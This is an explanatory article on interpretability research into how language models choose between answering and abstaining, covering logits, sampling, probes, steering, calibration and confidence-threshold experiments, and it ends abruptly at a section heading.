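# Do language models decide separately from what they write? Decision mechanisms and overcommitment to answers

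## How a language model turns a question into an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots and AI agents run on such networks. When a user asks a question, the model can commit, which means giving a substantive answer or taking an action such as a web search. It can also abstain, declining to answer because it lacks the knowledge or evidence, usually with some version of "I don't know". Abstaining differs from refusing, in which the model turns down a request as harmful or disallowed, whether or not it could have answered.

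Whichever of these happens, something has selected that kind of reply over the others. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have been trying to find out what. Part of their motive is practical, because models often answer confidently when they have no basis for an answer. The mechanics of text generation make the search difficult, and an easy question such as "What is the capital of France?" shows why.

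### From words to a running sum

Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. Each token has its own embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and the network works on these lists.

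The vectors then pass through the stack of layers that makes up a transformer. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the usual depth as 12 to 96 layers or more. Each layer has two main kinds of component.

Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the question mark computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. It turns the similarity scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average a third set of vectors, the "values". If the weight on "France" is 0.7, most of what arrives at the question mark comes from "France". Heads in these models cannot use later tokens. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayers, also called feedforward layers, process each position separately. They expand the vector, apply a nonlinear function and compress the result back to the original size.

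Neither kind of component overwrites what it receives. Each one adds its output to the vector already at that position, and this running vector is the residual stream. By the top of the stack, then:

final vector = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, treat this additive structure as central to the field, because it lets a researcher split a result into the contributions of individual components. (The sum leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which researchers usually hold fixed for a given input.)

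Attention and MLP sublayers also seem to have different roles when a model recalls a fact. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues that used a prompt about the Space Needle, where the correct continuation was "Seattle". MLP sublayers in early layers retrieved the fact at the position of the landmark's name. Attention in later layers then moved it to the last position, where the model predicts the next token. "Paris" plausibly reaches the end of the question about France in a similar way.

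### One distribution for every possible reply

At the last position, the network turns its final vector into a prediction. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the inner product of that vector with the final vector is the token's logit, a raw score that can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

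Suppose, unrealistically, that only four tokens have any chance of coming next. The numbers below are invented.

| Next token | How the reply would go on | Logit | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | "Paris." | 3.0 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| The | "The capital is Paris." | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| I | "I don't know." | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
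| Lyon | "Lyon." | 0.0 | 0.03 | under 0.01 | 0.10 |

"Paris" and the "I" of "I don't know" are in the same column and share a total probability of 1. The output has no separate value for whether to answer or abstain. If some component raised the logit of "I" from 1.5 to 3.5 and left the other logits alone, the probability of "I" would rise to 0.54 and that of "Paris" would fall from 0.61 to 0.33, even though the network's information about France had not changed. A low probability for an answer can therefore result from weak support for that answer or strong support for abstaining, and the probability alone is not enough to determine which.

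Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. In the table, the logit for "Paris" is 1.5 higher than the logit for "I", which makes "Paris" about 4.5 times as likely. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a difference as its main measure, taking the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer and subtracting the highest among tokens that begin an abstention. The sign of this difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

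The first token of a response may not show whether the model will answer or abstain. "The" might begin "The capital is Paris" or "The question does not say", and "I" might begin an answer, such as "I believe it is Paris", rather than an abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions in which options 1 to 4 were answers and option 5 was to abstain. A single digit then shows whether the model answered or abstained, but few users ask questions in this format.

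A high probability also doesn't mean that a statement is true. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. As Aboulalaâ points out, no term in that objective refers to the world, so a probable continuation is only a typical one. Later training stages push the model towards following instructions and giving replies that people prefer. The model picks up the habits of an assistant largely in these stages, including when to say "I don't know".

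### Picking a token

The network's part ends with the probabilities. A separate and much simpler procedure, the sampler, picks one token.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. With the table above, it gives "Paris" on every run and never starts with "I", which has a probability of 0.14. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so out of 100 runs about 61 would start with "Paris", 14 with "I" and 3 with "Lyon". The model would abstain about one time in seven, even though its internal computation is the same on every run, so one sampled "I don't know" is weak evidence about what the network computed. Nguyen and colleagues used greedy decoding for this sort of experiment, and so did Kumaran and colleagues for all but one of their models. Everyday products mostly use sampling because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, as Jurafsky and Martin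 (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*.

Operators can adjust the draw with temperature, a number that the software divides every logit by before the softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. In the last two columns, the chance of "I" is 0.04 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.21 at a temperature of 2. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that temperature does not change the model's knowledge, only how the sampler explores an existing distribution. Another common setting, top-k sampling, discards all but the *k* most probable tokens. With *k* set to 2, this imaginary model could never produce "I don't know", solely because of a setting outside the network.

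The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer string. If the chosen token was "I", the next is likely to be "don't". If it was "Lyon", the next may be a full stop or the start of a clause about Lyon. Each chosen token, including an unlucky draw, becomes part of the input for every later step. The loop continues until the sampler picks a special token that marks the end of the reply. Besides the visible words, later positions have access through attention heads to the internal vectors at earlier positions, so whatever the network computed while processing the question remains available as the reply grows.

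### Reasoning before the answer

Some models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought and often hidden from the user, before the final answer. The model generates these steps with the same loop it uses for the answer. The extra tokens help because a single pass through the layers can do only a limited amount of computation. To answer "What is 17 times 24?" immediately, a model must compute the first digit of 408 in one pass. If it first writes that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, each later pass can read those partial results from the text.

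Developers train reasoning models, generally by rewarding correct final answers, to produce long chains of thought by default. A non-reasoning model normally starts its answer immediately, though a user can ask it to think step by step. In a non-reasoning model, the last token of the question is the natural place to look for the model's choice of answer, since the answer begins right after it. In a reasoning model, hundreds or thousands of tokens may come between the question and the answer. The model might make its choice before the first of these tokens or while producing them, and the written reasoning may not accurately show which.

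### Reading and changing the inside

Three tools appear in nearly all of this research. The first is the probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's internal activations. A researcher might run 1,000 questions through a model, save the residual stream vector at the last token of each, and record whether the model went on to answer or abstain. The researcher would then train the probe on half the examples and test it on the other half. In the simplest case, the probe is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant.

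Success on the test half shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can mislead: later layers may not use the information it finds, it may have detected something that is only correlated with the target, and a complex enough probe can find patterns in noise. For instance, if a model mostly abstains on questions about minor football leagues, a probe that detects football will look like a probe that detects abstention. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly shuffled labels and see how much better the real one does. Failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form too complex for that probe.

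Activation steering goes further and changes the activations. The usual recipe takes the average vector over one set of cases, subtracts the average over a contrasting set, and adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model runs:

new vector = old vector + strength × steering vector

Kumaran and colleagues compared a model's activations on 25 questions where it was confident with those on 25 where it was not. They scaled the difference to 3% of the residual stream's usual size at each layer, then added it at between half and twice that strength. If abstention rises and falls with the strength of the added vector, the direction has a causal influence on abstention. This intervention, called steering, does not establish how the model normally produces the behaviour. The added vector may disturb several things at once or act through a path the model does not normally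 use. A direction that works on one task or model can also fail on another.

In ablation, researchers remove part of a model's computation and measure how its behaviour changes. They set the output of an attention head or MLP sublayer to zero, or to its average over many inputs. The average is often less disruptive, since the later layers may never have received an output of exactly zero in training. Researchers can also ablate a direction instead of a component, by subtracting from each vector the part that lies along it. If the direction came from a probe, this tests whether the model relied on the information the probe detected. In a related method, patching, researchers replace an activation with one from a different run. Meng and colleagues used patching for the Space Needle finding. They scrambled the landmark's name, which made "Seattle" improbable, and then restored the original activations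 piece by piece to see which of them made "Seattle" probable again.

If ablating a component makes a behaviour collapse, the component was necessary for that behaviour, at least on those inputs. If the behaviour doesn't change, the component may still normally contribute to it, because large models hold much of their information in several places. Barez and colleagues warn that a redundant pathway can preserve a behaviour after the usual one is removed.

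### Scoring a confidence signal

Accuracy is a poor score for a probe or a confidence measure. If a model answers 80% of questions and declines the rest, a probe that always outputs "answer" is right 80% of the time, even though it detects nothing about the individual question. Researchers therefore tend to report AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, two correct answers might have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong answers 0.8 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer (the exception is 0.7 against 0.8), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

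AUROC depends only on how a model's confidence scores rank its answers. A model that assigns 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one gets a perfect AUROC of 1, but its scores are useless as probabilities because they are poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. If a model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.90 and 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 0.20 in that range. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps across all confidence ranges, with each range weighted by its number of answers.

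When researchers compute confidence from the probability a model gives its chosen answer token, they usually correct it first by temperature scaling. They divide the logits by one constant, as in sampling, but choose the constant to minimise the calibration error on a separate set of questions. This doesn't change the model's answers. With two options, a constant of about 2.6 turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.70, which would correct the overconfident model.

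Kumaran and colleagues state that this correction cannot affect AUROC because it preserves the order of the confidences, which is always true with two options but not always with four. For example, a question with two close favourites (logits of 2.0 and 1.9, the others negligible) gets a confidence of 0.52, while a question with logits of 1, 0, 0 and 0 gets 0.48. Dividing all the logits by 0.5 reverses the order, because the first confidence becomes 0.55 and the second 0.71. How much this matters depends on how many questions have confidences that close together and how far the constant is from 1.

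### The two questions

A language model produces both answers and abstentions one token at a time, choosing each token from a single distribution over possible next tokens. The output alone therefore cannot settle the first question, whether the model computes the choice between answering and abstaining separately from the text. The model might have a decision module, a part or stage that selects what to do and that researchers can distinguish from whatever produces the content. Or "the choice" might be just a name for the fact that "Paris" scored higher than "I", the start of "I don't know". Distinguishing these possibilities requires evidence from inside the network and some agreement on what would count as separate.

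The second question is why models overcommit, meaning that they answer, act or stick to an earlier answer more firmly than their evidence warrants. A model's internal estimate of what it knows may be poor, the estimate may be sound but have too little effect on the output, or training may have made answering the default. Each cause would need a different fix.

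## What would count as a separate decision module

The idea that a language model decides separately from what it writes can mean at least four things. The weakest is that a probe can read information about the choice somewhere inside the network. A second is that a small, identifiable set of components, such as a few attention heads, produces the choice. A third is that the model has learned to compute the choice in a separate stage, before it works out the content of the answer. A fourth is that engineers have built a component into the model specifically to make the choice.

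Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A learned stage could be spread over thousands of components, and a compact set of components could operate at the same time as the components that retrieve the answer. An ordinary transformer has no built-in decision module, so the other three claims need experiments.

### Four tests

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would remain open |
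|---|---|---|
| Information about the choice is present | A probe predicts the choice on new questions before the output begins | Whether the model uses the information |
| A localised set of components makes the choice | Ablating or patching them changes the choice, and doing the same to other components does not | Whether they also produce the content |
| A learned stage makes the choice first | Researchers can read and alter the choice at a point where the content is still unsettled | Whether the stage serves other tasks |
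| A built-in part makes the choice | The part is in the design, and changing it changes the choice | Whether it responds to the evidence |

The first two tests are whether the choice can be read before the output and whether altering the candidate module changes that choice. The third is whether the choice and the content can vary independently, which a decision module requires by definition. Suppose researchers alter a candidate module so that a model abstains when asked for the capital of France. If they then make the model answer anyway, it should still write "Paris". If they instead replace the retrieved fact with an equally well-supported "Lyon", the model should be as willing to answer as before. With weaker support, the model ought to abstain more often whether or not the module is separate.

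The last test is whether the same mechanism works on many tasks. A mechanism that only works on multiple-choice questions could still be separate from the content, but it wouldn't be a general decision module. Breadth alone isn't evidence of a decision module, because the final step that turns vectors into logits is used in every task but doesn't make decisions.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that the first test establishes little on its own. In its experiment, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, judged whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid. The model answered "YES" every time, yet a probe on its middle layers separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. A separate text encoder reached only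 0.64, so the information came largely from the model's own processing.

That information also reached the output. The gap between the logits for "YES" and "NO" tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. But nearly all the gaps were far on the "YES" side of zero, so the differences never changed the answer. Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off by an amount fitted on other logical structures, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The model's assessment of the evidence was reasonably good, but its threshold for answering "YES" was badly placed. A probe result alone would not have distinguished this from a case where the information never reached the output.

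### The argument from a shared output

The simplest argument against a decision module needs no experiments:

1. When a model abstains, it writes text, such as "I don't know".
2. A model produces all its text from one distribution over possible next tokens.
3. Therefore, a model makes no decision to abstain apart from its choice of tokens.

Both premises are true of an ordinary chatbot. Even a web search usually begins as text that the surrounding software recognises as a command. Fleuret (2025), in *The Free Transformer*, takes a similar view of the standard transformer: "Its only decisions are the choices of the tokens themselves."

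However, the conclusion requires the further premise that outcomes which share an output also share the computation leading up to it, and there is no reason to assume this. For example, a car has only one speed at any moment, but the accelerator and the brake that control it are separate mechanisms.

The residual stream allows the same arrangement. In the earlier example, the logit for "Paris" was 1.5 higher than the logit for the "I" of "I don't know". Perhaps the components that retrieve the fact put "Paris" 4.0 ahead and others that respond to unfamiliar topics raised "I" by 2.5, or perhaps a single process produced the whole difference. The probabilities would be the same either way, but only in the first case would there be a separate group of components whose removal made the model more likely to answer without changing the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon". The commit-abstain circuit that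 Nguyen and colleagues describe may be an example of the first case.

A defender of the argument could reply that all these components only raise or lower logits, and that "deciding" is just a name for some of those changes. This is partly a dispute about words, but the two arrangements predict different experimental results. The difference matters to anyone who wants a model to abstain more often without making its answers worse.

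The argument does show that any separation must end before the output. Villuri and colleagues point out that if a model can only write "YES" or "NO" and uses greedy decoding, its answer depends entirely on whether the difference between two logits is above zero. Everything the network has computed about the evidence and about whether to answer can affect the output only through that difference.

### First-order and second-order confidence

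Researchers who study confidence in humans and animals also ask whether the process that makes a choice is the one that evaluates it, because people often realise that they have just made a mistake. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compared several accounts using a task in which a person judges whether something is moving left or right. The person's brain gets a noisy sample of evidence, and the person answers "right" if its value is positive and "left" if it is negative.

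In a first-order account, the same sample determines both the answer and the confidence in it. If samples average +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, with a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 0.05 leads to the answer "right" with a confidence of about 0.52, and a sample of 1 gives about 0.88. Confidence can never fall below 0.5, since any sample that favoured "left" would have produced the answer "left", so a purely first-order system can be unsure but can't conclude that it has probably just made an error.

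In a second-order account, a second process evaluates the choice. It uses its own sample of evidence, which is correlated with the first but not identical, and treats the person's answer as further evidence. The calculation is the same as for judging somebody else's answer. If the second sample strongly favours "left" after the person has answered "right", confidence can fall well below 0.5. In one simulation, Fleming and Daw set the second sample to zero, and confidence was still around 0.7 because the person's answers were usually right.

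They also describe an intermediate, "postdecisional" account, in which more evidence arrives after the choice and adds to the original sample. The added evidence is enough to detect errors without a separate evaluator. The three accounts are nested, and the second-order account reduces to the first-order one if its two samples are perfectly correlated and equally noisy. In all three, as the stimulus gets stronger, confidence rises for correct answers and falls for wrong ones, so this pattern doesn't distinguish them.

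A first-order account of a language model would equate confidence with how far the leading answer is ahead of its rivals. In a second-order account, other components would assess whether the model is likely to be right, perhaps from how familiar the topic is. Kumaran and colleagues propose that models form a confidence estimate and then compare it with a threshold. They present this as a functional description and make no claims about how a transformer implements it. They allow that confidence may come directly from generating the answer, as in a first-order account.

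First-order confidence does not rule out a decision module. A model could base its confidence directly on how far its top answer leads the alternatives and still have a distinct step that compares this confidence with a threshold. Altering the threshold would then change how often the model abstained without changing which answer it preferred. Conversely, a model could have an elaborate second-order evaluation that never affected its behavior.

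### The secret object in twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot answering the questions does not choose an object before it is asked to reveal one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and these narrow the set of possible objects. Their test was to regenerate the final reply, where the chatbot names the object. If it sometimes names a different object that also fits all its answers, it had not settled on either one beforehand.

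Later experiments mostly support them. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate runs, they asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2 and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model held a number and answered honestly, its rates of "yes" across the ten numbers would add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but this was probably a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

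Huang and colleagues' second experiment is weaker evidence. GPT-4o answered up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others by weight, length and similar properties, and it contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. But it still contradicted itself in 72.5% when they told it the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings. Many of the contradictions probably came from errors in answering, which can occur even when the object is fixed.

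In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) stopped games of Hangman after four turns and copied each conversation into several branches. They asked the model for its secret word in one branch and asked it to confirm or deny particular candidates in the others. Models with access only to the visible conversation confirmed only the word they had revealed in 2% to 12% of games. When the same models kept their private reasoning between turns, they did so in 82% to 98% of games. Shanahan and colleagues had predicted that such a hidden record would solve the problem.

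A transformer's internal vectors depend only on its fixed weights and the text so far. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that this includes the keys and values that the software stores between tokens, so they can't hold a number that was "picked" at random but never written down. They played five number-guessing games with ChatGPT Voice. Each time, it said it had chosen a five-digit number and then contradicted itself by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, and it then rejected that number.

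Consistent answers would not have proved that a number existed either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that had no secret number and made up each reply to fit all the previous ones. Its games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as with a host that had a real number.

These results concern arbitrary choices, which the preceding text leaves open. They don't rule out that a model can settle some things before it writes. A model that always arrived at 7 after the same opening words could recompute it at every turn without private memory, and a probe might find it. A secret can also be stored in the weights. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models to give hints about a secret word, then tracked the word's probability through the layers while a model wrote its hints.

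The choice to answer or abstain is closer to these last two cases than to twenty questions. The question and the weights determine what the model can retrieve about France. A choice that depends on what the model can retrieve could therefore be present before the first word of the reply, even in a model that can't keep a random number in mind.

### When the sampler makes the difference

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and the "I" of "I don't know" a probability of 0.4. If the sampler draws "I", the model abstains even though its probabilities favoured answering. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, calls the mistake of treating such an output as the one the model preferred "selection misattribution", and recommends looking at the order of the logits instead.

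The sampler meets some of the criteria for a decision module. It is a built-in part, it operates on every task, and a different random seed can turn an abstention into an answer with no change inside the network. But it selects between "Paris" and "Lyon" the same way it selects between "Paris" and "I" (the start of "I don't know"), so it does not separate the decision to answer from the content of the answer. It also has no information about the question beyond the probabilities it receives. It is reasonable to say that the network and the sampler produce an abstention jointly, with the sampler's share large when the probabilities are split 60/40 and negligible when they are split 99/1.

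If a model gives one choice a 60% probability and the other 40%, even a perfect probe could predict the sampled choice only 60% of the time, whereas with greedy decoding it could be right on every run. So if a probe predicts sampled replies poorly, the cause may be random sampling rather than a lack of information in the network.

Shkolnikov describes a similar check for hidden commitments. If a model uses greedy decoding until the final question of a guessing game, its internal state at that point is the same in every run. If the sampled answers then vary between, say, 3 and 7, the difference must come from the final sampling step.

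### Systems with a built-in separation

Fleuret's Free Transformer builds in an explicit choice about what to write. The motivating example is a model that writes positive and negative film reviews. A standard transformer infers which kind it is writing from the words so far, without ever explicitly choosing, so a few ambiguous words can mislead it. The Free Transformer can choose the kind of review with a random draw inside the network.

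An example with a coin shows why this might help. Suppose a hidden fair coin comes up 0 or 1, and each symbol in a sequence matches it 90% of the time. A model that knows the coin came up 1 can always give the next symbol a 0.9 probability of being 1. Without access to the coin, a model has to estimate it from the sequence and recalculate after every symbol. After a single 1, for instance, the correct probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.82.

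Halfway through its layers, the Free Transformer draws one of 65,536 values for each token position and feeds a corresponding vector into the next layer. During training, an additional encoder reads the whole passage and supplies values that suit it. A penalty limits how much information these values can carry, because otherwise the encoder could pass on the text the model is supposed to predict. This seems to have happened when Fleuret allowed 4 bits per token, and benchmark performance collapsed.

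To find out what the random values controlled, Fleuret trained a small version on strings that contained a block of eight identical letters at a random position. With a limit of 1/8 bit per token, outputs that shared the same random values had the block in almost the same place. With a limit of 1/64 bit, they did not, and the model behaved like a standard transformer.

A larger version, with 8 billion parameters and a limit of half a bit, scored 0.299 on the programming benchmark HumanEval+, against 0.268 for a standard model trained on the same amount of text. It scored 0.623 against 0.592 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Several other results were about the same or slightly worse, including 0.535 against 0.542 on a set of science questions. The encoder added about 3% to the computation.

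Fleuret did not test abstention. The draws are uniformly random, which suits arbitrary choices such as the position of a block of letters. But a useful choice to abstain has to depend on evidence, and the draws contain no information about what the model knows.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, puts the separation outside the model, in a gate that can block an answer after the model has drafted it. The gate uses three scores between 0 and 1. Self-consistency is the share of three sampled responses that agree. Paraphrase stability measures how similar the response remains when the question is reworded. Citation coverage is the fraction of the response's content words that appear in the supplied documents. The gate then computes:

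support deficit = 1 − (self-consistency + paraphrase stability + citation coverage) / 3

If the deficit is above 0.55, the system abstains, whatever the model wrote. Premise 1 of the shared-output argument is false of this system, because it can abstain without the model writing an abstention. An operator can also change the threshold without changing the draft.

Hintsanen tested the gate on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini answered 38% of questions when it should have abstained, and the gate reduced this to 20% without blocking any of the ten answerable questions. The gate's main weakness was questions for which two documents gave conflicting answers, where it let through 70% of responses. The model tended to pick one document and stick to it. In these cases the scores were at least 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, so the deficit was at most 0.54, just under the threshold.

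This may be because the gate, though separate from the model, relies mostly on further responses from the same model, which repeat the same mistake. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, a second-order evaluator detects fewer errors as its evidence becomes more closely correlated with the evidence behind the choice.

A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient did better on the conflicting documents. It eliminated GPT-4o-mini's unsupported answers, but the model also abstained on one of the ten answerable questions. Adding the gate to the instruction did not change the overall scores for two of the three models.

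The gate was more useful for GPT-3.5-turbo, which followed the instruction less reliably. On 100 further questions with no documents, it abstained 62 times with only the instruction and 100 times with the gate. However, Hintsanen counted every answer as a failure, even if it was true, so the test measures how reliably the gate blocks answers, not whether the gate can detect what a model doesn't know.

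## How confidence governs the choice to answer or abstain

Hintsanen's gate abstains when a score crosses a threshold that an operator can change. An ordinary model has no such setting, but it might still abstain whenever its confidence falls below some implicit threshold. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in four phases. They measured each model's confidence when it had to answer, gave it the option to abstain, steered one model's activations, and finally told the models which threshold to use.

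### Measuring confidence before the model can abstain

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 hard factual questions. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write three wrong options for each, ranging from plausible to unrelated. For a question asking who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the unrelated option is "Golden Gate".

In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four options for each of 1,000 questions. The confidence measure was the probability of the chosen digit, after temperature scaling on a separate 1,000 questions. Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Every question had a correct option, but the prompt warned that some might not and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

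The confidence came from Phase 1, which matters because the abstain option in Phase 2 takes probability away from the answers. Confidence measured in Phase 2 would therefore predict abstention even if it had no effect on the choice to abstain.

Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form:

probability of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* × (confidence − indifference point)))

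The indifference point is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. The slope *b* sets how quickly abstention falls as confidence rises, and its inverse, 1/*b*, is the policy temperature. When the policy temperature is near zero, the model switches from abstaining to answering at a strict cut-off, and when it is high, the change is gradual. Policy temperature describes the model's behaviour and is unrelated to the sampler's temperature setting.

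For GPT-4o, the indifference point was about 77% and the slope was 5.26 per unit of confidence, so the policy temperature was about 19 percentage points. The curve gives an abstention rate of 74% at a confidence of 57%, which is 20 points below the indifference point, and 26% at a confidence of 97%, which is 20 points above it. A strict cut-off at 77% would give rates of 100% and 0% at those two confidence levels.

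The 77% indifference point depends on including other predictors in the fit, such as question difficulty. A fit with confidence alone has a similar slope (4.87) but an indifference point of only 56%. It predicts 49% abstention at 57% confidence and 12% at 97% confidence. The gradual slope is therefore better established than the exact threshold.

| Model | Correct when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Indifference point |
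|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |

The analysis excludes a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The claim that confidence governs abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstain fairly often. The experiment does not explain the behaviour of Llama, which came closest of the five to overcommitment.

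Among the models that did abstain, confidence predicted abstention better than the alternatives did. For GPT-4o, the alternatives were the question's difficulty (how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs with the options shuffled), its similarity to text from Wikipedia, and its topic and wording. When all of these were fitted together, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any other. But confidence alone left most of the variation unexplained, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 means predicting the same abstention rate for every question and 1 means perfect prediction.

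Abstaining also made GPT-4o only slightly more accurate. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, up from 63.7% when it had to answer them all. If its answers had been the same in both phases, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. The gain was small partly because GPT-4o's confidence predicted correctness only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.75. Gemma's confidence was a worse predictor, with an AUROC of 0.63.

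Something besides this confidence measure affects abstention. Adding the confidence that the models stated in words improved the predictions for all four, which Kumaran and colleagues see as a possible sign of second-order evaluation. In Gemma, the two measures together predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.72. Gemma's activations just before its Phase 1 answer contained further information, even though it had no option to abstain at that point. After controlling for both measures, Kumaran and colleagues could still predict abstention from these activations with an AUROC of 0.77. They have not identified what this information is.

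### Steering Gemma towards and away from answering

Phase 3 used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations were accessible, to test whether confidence causes the choice to answer or abstain. To build their steering vector, Kumaran and colleagues chose high-confidence and low-confidence questions based on the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. In the high-confidence group, the average probability was 0.64 for the best answer and 0.12 for abstaining. In the low-confidence group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27.

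Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering.

A mediation analysis then estimated how steering had this effect. The method is common in medicine. If a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure, researchers can estimate how much the drug lowers blood pressure and how much lower blood pressure reduces the risk, then multiply the two. Kumaran and colleagues considered two paths:

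- The confidence path was the change in the margin between the best answer and abstaining. It accounted for 67.1% of the total effect.
- The policy path was the change in the curve that relates confidence to abstention. If steering made Gemma abstain less often at the same confidence, the effect would go here. It accounted for 26.2%.

An effect outside both paths remained, and it was 39% as large as the total effect, so the three percentages add up to about 132%. They can exceed 100% because the logistic curve is not a straight line, so they should not be read as shares of a whole. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge this and use the relative sizes to conclude that steering mostly changed Gemma's confidence and left its policy largely unchanged.

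### How much of the mediation result is built in

The confidence path includes the probability of abstaining, which weakens this conclusion. Gemma used greedy decoding, so it abstained when the margin was negative, meaning that the abstain option was more probable than the best answer. The confidence path measures the change in this margin. Anything that makes Gemma abstain on a question it would have answered must therefore lower the margin, whether or not it affects how sure Gemma is of its answer.

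An example shows how this could mislead. Before steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25, which leaves 0.38 for the other three answers. Suppose an intervention raises only the logit of the abstain option, until its probability is 0.40. The four answers shrink in proportion, and the best one falls to 0.30. The margin drops from 0.12 to −0.10, so Gemma abstains, and the analysis counts the drop of 0.22 as lost confidence. Yet the best answer still has 49% of the four answers' combined probability, as before. The intervention changed only Gemma's willingness to abstain, which the policy path was meant to capture.

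Kumaran and colleagues found a version of this problem in their Phase 4 data. When the abstain option was present, the probability of GPT-4o's best answer followed its choice to abstain so closely that knowing the instructed threshold added little. They concluded that this measure already reflected the decision, so they used Phase 1 confidence to predict behaviour instead. However, their mediation analysis still relies on probabilities measured with the abstain option present. They repeated it with controls for question difficulty and got 71%, but these controls don't remove the overlap between the probabilities and the decision.

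The steering vector has a similar weakness. Its two groups also differed in the probability of abstaining, so it may combine a direction for confidence with a direction for willingness to answer. The vector worked on new questions and was most effective around the middle of the network, at layer 31, so it probably acted on something that Gemma computes well before the final logits. However, this could be a preference for answering rather than confidence in the answer.

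Two tests would help to separate these. One is to steer Gemma with the Phase 1 prompt, where it can't abstain, and see whether its confidence in its answers still rises and falls. The other is to recompute the confidence path from the probabilities of the four answers alone, rescaled to add up to 1. Kumaran and colleagues used this rescaling to compare Phases 1 and 2, and found that the models' probabilities for the answers changed more between phases on questions where they abstained. GPT-4o's top answer was the same in both phases on 82% of questions. Offering the option to abstain can therefore affect the content of the answers as well as the choice to answer or abstain, although the Phase 2 prompt also contained a new warning that may have had the same effect.

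### Telling models which threshold to use

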